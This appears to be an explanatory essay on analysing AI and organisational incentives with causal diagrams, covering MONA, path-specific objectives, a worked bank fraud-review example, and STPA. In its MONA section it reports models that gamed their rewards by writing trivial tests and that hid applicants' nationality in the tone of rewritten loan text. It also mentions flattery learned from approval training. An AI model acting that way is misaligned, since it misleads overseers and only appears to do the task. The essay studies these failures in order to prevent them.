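*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an incentive using two conditions: the agent can cause an event, and the event raises its reward. In the diagram, a path from the decision to X means the agent can influence X, and a path from X to the reward means that X can affect the reward.

The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let o be what the actor observes and U its reward under an optimal policy. Let U with the subscript X(d) be the reward if X alone took the value that some other decision d would have given it. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy, there is a d for which

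E[U_X(d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Suppose the model can write a cautious summary, which the reviewer approves 60% of the time, or a confident one, which she approves 80% of the time. The confident summary is longer, and the developer deducts 0.05 for length. Its expected reward is still higher, 0.75 against 0.60, so it is the optimal choice. If the model wrote the confident summary but the reviewer held the belief that the cautious one would have produced, the expected reward would be 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The drop of 0.20 from 0.75 is the part of the reward that flows through her belief.

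In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same comparison as giving the actor two copies of its decision. The first copy affects the world only through X, and the second affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the reward, the actor has an instrumental control incentive on X.

The incentive requires a path from the decision through X to the reward. Without one, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward. To show that such a path always makes the incentive possible, Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, so choosing 1 gives a reward of 1 and choosing 0 gives a reward of 0.

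The incentive to influence the reviewer's belief need not lead to deception, since an accurate, well-organised summary also earns its reward by changing what she believes. But the path is the same for honest and dishonest persuasion, and approval training has produced flattery in practice, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, gives almost the same example, of a person approving a credible-sounding summary that misses key points. The paper adds that using a second AI to advise the reviewer does not remove the path through her belief. The adviser may make her harder to fool, but it also gives the model an incentive to fool the adviser.

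### Paying for a later check

Now suppose the office stops rewarding the model for approval. Instead, the model earns 1 if its conclusion matches the finding of an auditor, who decides the case some months later from the original documents, without seeing the summary or the verdict.

documents → auditor's finding → **reward** ← **summary**

**summary** → reviewer's belief → verdict

The summary still affects what the reviewer believes, but her belief no longer affects the reward. Because there is no longer a path from the summary through her belief to the reward, the model no longer has an incentive to influence her. The documents now have value of information even if she never opens them, because they help the model predict the finding.

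This works only if the office has drawn every arrow. Ordinary office habits can restore the path.

| What the office does | Path that remains | How to cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the summary in the auditor's file | Summary → auditor's belief → finding → reward | Hide the summary |
| Lets the auditor see the reviewer's verdict | Summary → reviewer's belief → verdict → finding → reward | Hide the verdict |
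| Audits only stopped payments | Summary → reviewer's belief → verdict → whether an audit happens → reward | Pick cases at random, before the verdict |
| Lets the auditor collect new evidence from the claimant | Summary → reviewer's belief → verdict → claimant's reply → finding → reward | Audit the documents as they stood |

The last path is easy to miss. A claimant who has lost her payment may move house and never receive the auditor's letter, and the auditor may count her silence against her.

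Selective audits could reverse the intended incentive. If unaudited summaries automatically earn 1 and audited ones match the finding 70% of the time, the model earns most by persuading the reviewer to pay every claim.

Even a fully independent auditor can be wrong. The model is rewarded for matching the auditor's finding, so if auditors habitually mistake backdated wages for fraud, the model gets more reward by making the same mistake.

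### A test on language models

When a model takes several steps, a different risk arises because an early step can influence the rewards for later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used the instrumental control test to design MONA, a training method that avoids this risk, and tried it on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward for a task, so each action has paths to every later reward. MONA trains each action only on its own reward, which can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The training objective therefore no longer includes the paths from one action to the rewards for later actions.

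In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Models trained the ordinary way learned to write correct but trivial tests, then passed them with code that did not solve the problem. Models trained with MONA were trained on the same rewards for each step and scored lower on them, but did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

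In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and questioned the same finances when the applicant was English. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

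MONA and the delayed audit have opposite weaknesses. The audit removes the path through the reviewer's belief, but it is safe only if the summary cannot affect what happens before the finding. MONA removes paths through later events but leaves an incentive to make the overseer think well of each action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues restored a later path when they replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan decision, and the summaries began to encode nationality again.

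MONA can also reduce performance, because a model won't learn a good strategy if the overseer cannot see its value in advance. The researchers doubt that MONA could easily have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players at first. They did not recommend using MONA for the systems of early 2025.

### Leaving one path out of the reward

Sometimes a developer wants to keep a reward but stop it from encouraging influence over one particular variable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable delicate if it is hard to say what its value should be and easy for deliberate action to do harm through it. A person's political beliefs may be an example. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the delicate variable had developed without the agent's influence. In symbols, the agent chooses an action a to maximise

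U(a, Z(ā))

where Z(ā) is the value that the delicate variable Z would have had under a default action ā. A system that recommends posts, for example, could earn reward for the clicks it would get if users' opinions had stayed as they were. It would still benefit from finding posts they like, but not from changing what they like.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the drawback with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. When the person's position is the delicate variable, the agent takes the long path and gets 1. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because its objective lets it respond to the person's position but gives it no reason to change that position.

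The drawbacks were much smaller in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' preferences still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary training. The simulated users grew to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences. Removing a system's incentive to influence something protects that thing only if accidental influence does little harm.

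The method would fail badly on the summary model. Nearly all of the model's reward flows through the reviewer's belief, so if the developer left that path out, only the length penalty would remain. The highest-scoring summary would then be the shortest possible one. The developer would need a source of reward that does not depend on the reviewer's belief, such as a separate check of the facts.

To use path-specific objectives, developers must also estimate what would have happened under different circumstances. Experiments alone cannot provide this estimate for effects more than one step ahead, so developers need a simulator or further assumptions.

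A developer could instead use an impact measure, which penalises any change in the delicate variable. This gives the agent a reason to control the variable to keep it from changing. Ward and colleagues note that a recommender might then discourage users from discovering new interests. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, thinks a penalty is more suitable when designers know what value they want to protect and want the system to defend it against other influences too.

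### What the tests can miss

A missing arrow can lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that there is no incentive. Designers know many of the arrows because they built the reward, but they may not know, for example, that a clerk staples the summary to the auditor's file. Including a doubtful arrow is safer than omitting it, since an extra arrow can add a path from the decision to the reward but never remove one.

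The analyst also has to decide what counts as the actor. Carey gives the example of a program that learns to predict the reward from each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. If we draw the whole program as an actor maximising reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state that produces the reward. If we draw only the part that picks the action, its utility is the predicted reward, and the future state becomes a side effect. The program behaves the same way however we draw it, so redrawing it does not make it safer. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) makes the related point that the causal structure a learning algorithm optimises may differ from the real one.

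Even with the right diagram, the tests are much better at ruling incentives out than at establishing them. A path means only that there would be an incentive under some set of numbers. The diagram looks the same whether a confident summary raises approval from 60% to 80% or from 60% to 60.1%, so the office needs data to find the size of the effect.

The basic results also assume a single decision by an actor that chooses optimally. Carey shows that the tests can still rule out incentives when one actor makes several decisions, if the analyst treats all but one as chance nodes. But whether an incentive is present may depend on the other decisions. For example, if a combination lock opens at 9-9, the second digit matters only if the first is 9.

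Causal diagrams are harder to analyse when they include several actors. The summary diagram treats the reviewer's belief as a fixed response to what she reads, but she may learn that the model exaggerates and begin to discount its confidence. The model may then adapt to her, as in the inspection game. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that extra information can hurt an actor if others know the actor has it and change their behaviour.

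*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) provides a framework in which each actor has its own decisions and utilities, and *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) analyses how outside interventions affect such games. Carey explains that treating another actor as strategic could rule out some incentives that the single-actor tests allow, but could also reveal influences that the original diagram doesn't show. In 2024 he still left a full analysis of incentives with several actors to future work.

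A trained model may also never have learned to use a path that would increase its reward, or may have motives that its reward did not create. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive has an effect only if it enters the agent's decision problem, however people describe it. It therefore proposes building incentives into the software that runs an agent and measuring whether the agent's behaviour changes.

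Carey found only a few practical uses of these concepts by 2024, partly because most leading AI systems have no causal model that developers can readily inspect. Theoretical work has continued, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

One practical use Carey cites is a 2024 study by Ward and others, which applied a behavioural version of the test to language models. The idea is to check whether an agent would act differently if the effect in question were already guaranteed. For example, the benefits office could tell its model that the reviewer has already decided to approve. If the model then dropped its confident tone, that would be evidence that it had used the tone to change her belief.

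## How is a deployed system analysed, step by step?

An investigator can apply the preceding ideas in nine steps. The example is a bank that holds suspicious payments, and all the numbers are invented.

### The bank and its payment holds

The bank handles 100,000 payments a day. A model estimates the probability that each one is fraudulent, and the bank holds those that score 5% or more, about 1,000 a day. Ten analysts then either confirm a hold, which blocks the payment, or release it. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose held payments get one of only three scores and the scores are calibrated.

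| Group | Score | Payments per day | Frauds among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 600 | 30 |
| Middle | 20% | 300 | 60 |
| High | 80% | 100 | 80 |

An analyst can decide after a two-minute glance, or she can make a ten-minute full check that includes a call to the customer. We assume that a full check always shows whether the payment is fraudulent. Her bonus depends on a monthly score. She loses 0.1 points for each minute she spends on a payment, 4 points for each complaint about an honest payment she blocked, and 8 points for each fraud she released that is discovered before the month's score closes. Every month, the contractor that built the model retrains it on the analysts' decisions, labelling confirmed holds as fraud and all other payments as honest.

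### Steps 1 and 2: list the actors and everything each could do

The list should include anyone whose behaviour affects the results, even people with no official role. Customers belong on it because their complaints change the analysts' scores, and fraudsters because they adapt their methods to whatever gets through.

| Actor | Usual actions | Abstaining, escalating or stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Score a payment | Mark it as unlike anything in the training data |
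| Analyst | Confirm or release, after a glance or a full check | Pass it to a specialist, or report a pattern of bad holds |
| Fraud manager | Set targets, penalties and the 5% cut-off | Suspend the model |
| Contractor | Retrain the model and choose which version to supply | Delay retraining until late fraud reports arrive |
| Customer | Accept a block or complain | Leave the bank |
| Fraudster | Send payments that look ordinary | Move to another bank |

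The last column is easy to neglect because nobody records actions that aren't taken. It should include even actions that the software doesn't allow. This bank's model can only give a score, so its score for a new type of payment is a guess.

### Step 3: fill in the payoffs

Suppose that blocking an honest payment does $100 of harm on average, including harm to the customer, and releasing a fraudulent one does $900. The bank wants its decisions to reflect these costs.

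The analyst loses points only for errors that come to light. Half of the customers with wrongly blocked payments complain, usually within two days, so she loses an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 points per wrongful block. Victims of a missed fraud typically notice it about six weeks later. Only a quarter notice before her score closes, so she loses an average of 0.25 × 8 = 2 points per missed fraud.

| Actor | Honest payment blocked | Fraud released | When the actor finds out |
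|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $100 | $900 | Complaints within days, frauds after weeks |
| Fraud manager | $1 of bonus | $3 of bonus | Weekly complaint count, quarterly loss report |
| Analyst | 2 points | 2 points | Two days if the customer complains, about six weeks for a fraud |
| Contractor | Counts as a success | Counts as a false alarm | Never |

The contractor earns more when analysts confirm a larger share of the model's holds. It sees only the analysts' decisions, so a hold they wrongly confirm looks correct, and a fraud they release looks like the model's mistake.

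### Step 4: compare each threshold with the intended one

By the threshold rule, the bank should block a payment if the chance of fraud is above 100/(100 + 900) = 10%. The analyst's own threshold is 2/(2 + 2) = 50%, and the manager's is 1/(1 + 3) = 25%.

All three thresholds lead to the same decisions on the low and high groups. They differ on the middle group, which the bank would block if nobody could check it further. The analyst does better by releasing it. The manager would release it too, so he or she has little reason to correct her.

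### Step 5: check whether careful review repays its effort

A full check takes eight minutes longer than a glance, and the analyst loses 0.8 points for the extra time. If she releases a middle-group payment after a glance, her expected loss from a missed fraud is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. A full check would save her those 0.4 points but lose her 0.8, so she doesn't do one. The same comparison rules out full checks in the other two groups.

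The bank would gain a lot from these checks. Even if analysts followed its 10% threshold and blocked the whole middle group, 80% of those payments would be honest, so checking one would avoid $80 of harm on average. A check takes eight minutes of staff time, which costs about $6. The bank also has enough staff, because its ten analysts have a total of 4,800 minutes a day, enough to glance at every held payment and fully check 350.

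### Step 6: look for sensible actions that earn nothing

An analyst who is unsure about a payment can pass it to a specialist, who takes 40 minutes. That time counts as hers, so she loses 4 points. If she decides after a glance instead, she loses only 1 point on average, even when the chance of fraud is 50%, the most doubtful case. She therefore has no reason to escalate any payment.

If the bank stopped the clock during escalation and charged nothing for it, she would gain by escalating all her payments. Together, the analysts would then create 667 hours of specialist work a day. A small charge for each escalation could prevent this, but the bank would have to consider the specialists' time when setting it.

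Reporting a fault can also go unrewarded. Suppose a property company changes its account number and the model starts holding 40 tenants' rent payments a day. An analyst who spends 20 minutes explaining this to the contractor loses 2 points, while most of the benefit goes to tenants and colleagues. The contractor has a similar problem, because its contract requires monthly retraining and pays nothing extra for waiting until more frauds have been discovered.

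### Step 7: trace how each actor can influence its own measure

A causal diagram helps here. At the bank, several paths from an actor's decisions to its own measure are easy to miss:

- **Analyst:** the clock starts when she opens a payment, so she can read the summary in the queue first and leave the difficult ones for colleagues.
- **Manager:** she can record a missed fraud as the customer's own mistake, which removes it from the loss report.
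- **Contractor:** it can supply a version that holds only payments analysts are sure to confirm, or one that displays more persuasive reasons beside the score.

Training doesn't reward the model for persuading analysts if each round only fits it to past labels. But if the contractor repeatedly chooses the version with the most confirmed holds, those choices will still favour versions that persuade analysts.

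### Step 8: predict the errors

The first predicted failure is that analysts will release the middle group after a glance. That would let through 90 frauds a day, including the 30 in the low group.

Second, the model will learn from wrong labels. Those 90 frauds enter the training data as honest payments, and 20 honest payments from the high group enter as frauds. Most victims won't notice until after the next retraining. A new version that fitted these labels perfectly would stop holding payments from the low and middle groups. Analysts would then confirm all of its holds instead of 10%, which would look like a great improvement, but the 90 frauds a day would pass without review.

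Suppose the manager notices the missed frauds and cuts the penalty for a complaint from 4 points to 0.4. The analyst now loses 0.2 points on average for a wrongful block, and her threshold falls to 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. This is close to the bank's threshold, so she blocks the middle group, but she still has no reason to check it. The table compares this change with two alternatives.

| Policy | Frauds released per day | Honest payments blocked | Cost of errors | Wrong labels |
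|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every hold unread | 0 | 830 | $83,000 | 830 |
| Present incentives | 90 | 20 | $83,000 | 110 |
| Smaller penalty for complaints | 30 | 260 | $53,000 | 290 |
| Every missed fraud counts, however late | 30 | 20 | $29,000 | 50 |

Under the present incentives, the analysts' work is worth nothing to the bank, because errors cost as much as they would if no held payment were released. The smaller complaint penalty largely fixes the first failure but worsens the second. Wrong labels rise from 110 to 290 a day, and most of them now mark honest payments as fraudulent. Later versions of the model, trained on these labels, would hold more payments like these, and the analysts would have less reason to listen to the customers who complain.

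The last row shows a better change, in which the bank keeps each month's score open until late frauds have surfaced. The analyst then loses the full 8 points for a missed fraud. For a middle-group payment, either decision after a glance now has an expected loss of 1.6 points, so a full check is worth the extra 0.8. She fully checks every payment in that group and none in the others, which takes the team 4,400 of its 4,800 minutes.

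This prediction assumes that every fraud eventually surfaces and that she cares as much about a penalty in three months as about one today. If she gives the later penalty half as much weight, a full check saves her only 0.8 points and she no longer gains by making it.

### Step 9: test the predictions

The payoffs are partly guesses, and people don't always respond to them as the arithmetic suggests. The investigator should write down the expected results before collecting any data, because an explanation chosen afterwards can seem to fit almost any result.

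**The investigator audits a random sample of cases nobody acted on.** At the bank, these include the holds that analysts released and the 99,000 payments a day that the model never held. In a sample of 100 released middle-group payments, the investigator should find about 20 frauds, without waiting for victims to notice them. Payments that were never held need much larger samples, because even a sample of 1,000 with no fraud would be compatible with a fraud rate of 0.3%, or nearly 300 frauds a day. Sampling heavily just below the 5% cut-off and lightly elsewhere is more efficient. The investigator then weights each result by the number of payments it represents.

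The investigator could **plant known errors** by disguising 50 old frauds as new payments with a score of 20% and mixing them into a month's work. If the payoff table is right, analysts will release nearly all of them. If they catch 35, they are more careful than their incentives suggest, perhaps because they take pride in the work. The bank should not pay a bonus for catching these frauds during the test, because that would change the behaviour it wants to measure. The investigator could also give some analysts the same cases without a time limit. If they still miss the frauds, the problem is skill or information rather than time.

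**One step is to compare decisions before and after a target changes.** Suppose the bank cuts the complaint penalty in only one of two offices. Analysts in that office should then confirm more of the middle group and treat the other groups as before. If their confirmation rate for the middle group rises from 10% to 70%, while the other office's rises from 10% to 15%, the estimated effect of the cut is 60 − 5 = 55 percentage points. A similar rise in all three groups would suggest another cause, such as a news story about fraud.

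**The investigator asks reviewers what they would be blamed for.** She can ask analysts who would find out if they released a fraud, how soon, and what would happen to them. She can also ask how many wrongful blocks would be as bad for them as one missed fraud. An answer of four implies a blocking threshold of 1/(1 + 4) = 20%, not the 50% in the payoff table. Someone outside the analysts' chain of command should do the interviews, because analysts take a risk by admitting that they release payments after a glance.

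In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) also interview staff when they analyse organisations. One of their example findings is that project managers earn more for meeting schedules and budgets than for quality and safety. They add that staff often know how to solve their problems but are too busy. A model's answers about hypothetical cases can differ from what it actually does, so investigators have to run it on real tasks instead.

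### When to repeat the analysis

A model that sorts payments better can undo a successful fix. Suppose the bank counts every missed fraud, and a new version of the model moves 36 of the 60 middle-group frauds into the high group. The middle group then has 264 payments and 24 frauds, a rate of about 9%. Releasing one of these payments after a glance loses the analyst 24/264 × 8 = 0.73 points on average, slightly less than the 0.8 points for a full check, so she stops checking them. The number of frauds released rises from 30 a day to 54, and the daily cost of errors rises from $29,000 to $50,600.

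The bank can work out in advance when this will happen. A full check saves the analyst 8p points on a payment she would otherwise release, where p is the chance of fraud, so it stops being worthwhile when p falls below 10%. Leveson and Thomas recommend writing down the assumptions behind a safety measure and setting "signposts", which are events that trigger a review of those assumptions. The bank's signposts would include a fraud rate below 10% in the middle group, a new target, a retrained model, a new type of payment or a loss of staff. With eight analysts instead of ten, for example, the bank would have time for only 230 of the 300 full checks it needs each day.

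*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a related rule for advanced AI. Safeguards must match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The bank's model outgrew its safeguard just by making fewer mistakes.

### Recording the results in a Reward Report

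*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what an automated system optimises and how this changes after deployment. The document is designed for systems that learn from feedback, including ordinary models that developers retrain on new data. The bank might fill in its six sections as follows.

| Section | Possible entry for the bank |
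|---|---|
| System details | The bank and its contractor, and the dates on which each reward applied |
| Optimization intent | Rewarded: agreement with analysts' decisions. Monitored but not rewarded: frauds found in random audits. Known failure: the model stops holding what analysts release |
| Institutional interface | Whom a block affects, and how a customer can contest it |
| Implementation | Monthly retraining, although most frauds surface after about six weeks |
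| Evaluation | Results of audits and planted frauds |
| System maintenance | Review every six months, or when middle-group fraud falls below 10%, with a log of changes |

Gilbert and colleagues see the log as the main difference from other documents about AI models, which usually describe a system at one point in time. Each entry records the reason for a change and what people have learned since the previous version. If the bank had recorded why it cut the complaint penalty, a later manager could see that the surge in wrongful blocks began with a deliberate decision.

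The main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from users. The report on it raises practical questions, such as how often Meta will retrain the model, what outputs would lead the designers to take it offline, and who can veto its public use.

The format needs an addition for systems with reviewers. Gilbert and colleagues say it is most useful where a system's actions have clear and automatic results. They acknowledge that it may not capture how people respond to recommendations, for example when a doctor follows a wrong recommendation because it comes with a paragraph of reasoning. None of their suggested questions covers a reviewer's pay, workload or blame, so the bank should attach the analysts' payoff table.

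There is some evidence that people have taken up Reward Reports, mostly in teaching and research. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* introduces them to students. The project's own page offers a template and a guide for contributors, but names no organisation that uses the reports routinely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly recommends that developers of language models document the whole reward specification, including rubrics, prompts and thresholds, and keep a record of each version. It also recommends looking for outputs that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks.

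Reward Reports grew out of a policy paper that Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* summarises. One risk it lists is choosing too short a time horizon, which can leave others to bear the later harm. The bank makes this mistake when it finalises an analyst's score after a month.

### Comparison with hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in complex systems, used in aviation, carmaking and other industries. The investigator first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. She then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, she considers four ways it could be unsafe, then works out what could cause each one.

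The table applies this to an analyst's decision to block a payment. The last column adds a cause from the incentive analysis.

| Type of unsafe action | At the bank | A possible incentive behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The analyst releases a fraud | Most missed frauds surface after her score closes |
| Wrong | She blocks an honest payment | A call to the customer takes too long |
| Badly timed | She leaves a hard payment until the next shift | The clock starts only when she opens it |
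| Too short or too long | A block stays in place after the customer proves the payment is honest | Nobody gains by lifting it |

STPA and incentive analysis both look for failures that can happen when every part works as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that each AI model may work exactly as trained and still contribute to a hazard.

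STPA also covers failures that have nothing to do with incentives. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, USENIX, 2024) describes software that reduces a service's computing quota when the service uses less than its share. In 2021, faulty data made a critical service appear to need far less than it did. The software scheduled a cut and waited several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a warning, and the cut caused a major outage. A payoff table would probably have missed this, because nobody gained from the error or from staying silent. An STPA diagram makes it easier to notice that a warning has no route to a person.

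Incentive analysis can estimate how strongly the rewards favour an error, and when a change will make them favour avoiding it. STPA has no step for calculating what each person gains, although Leveson and Thomas consider rewards when they study organisations. An investigator can therefore use payoff tables in the last step of STPA to explain why someone would take an unsafe action.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a hypothetical AI company that uses other models and a human auditor to monitor an agent it doesn't trust. One unsafe action it identifies is the auditor reporting that malicious code is trustworthy. Incentive analysis could help here, because the auditor's workload and what she would lose by raising a false alarm would affect how likely she is to make that mistake.

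### Has any such procedure prevented failures?

The best evidence on STPA concerns how many problems it finds. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent results are less favourable. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA and two older methods to train doors, car brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced more safety requirements but took these beginners longer. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with STPA and FMEA, one of the older methods, and got similar results from both.

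Mylius cites a Google pilot of STPA in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Google judged in hindsight that finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, states that a team at Google has prevented major incidents by using STPA during design, but the summary of the talk gives no data.

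Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that most people who attended Google's STPA workshops enjoyed them but did not go on to analyse their own systems. Their incentives may be part of the reason, since the analysis takes time now and its benefit is that an outage doesn't happen later.

None of these sources compares later failures in systems that had an STPA analysis with failures in similar systems that did not. The nine-step incentive procedure has even less support. Experiments support several of its parts, but the procedure as a whole has no track record, and neither do Reward Reports. A bank with many offices could test the procedure by applying it in half of them, chosen at random, and comparing missed frauds and wrongful blocks a year later. The bank would need random audits in every office to count both kinds of error, because complaints and reported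 frauds would miss many of them.
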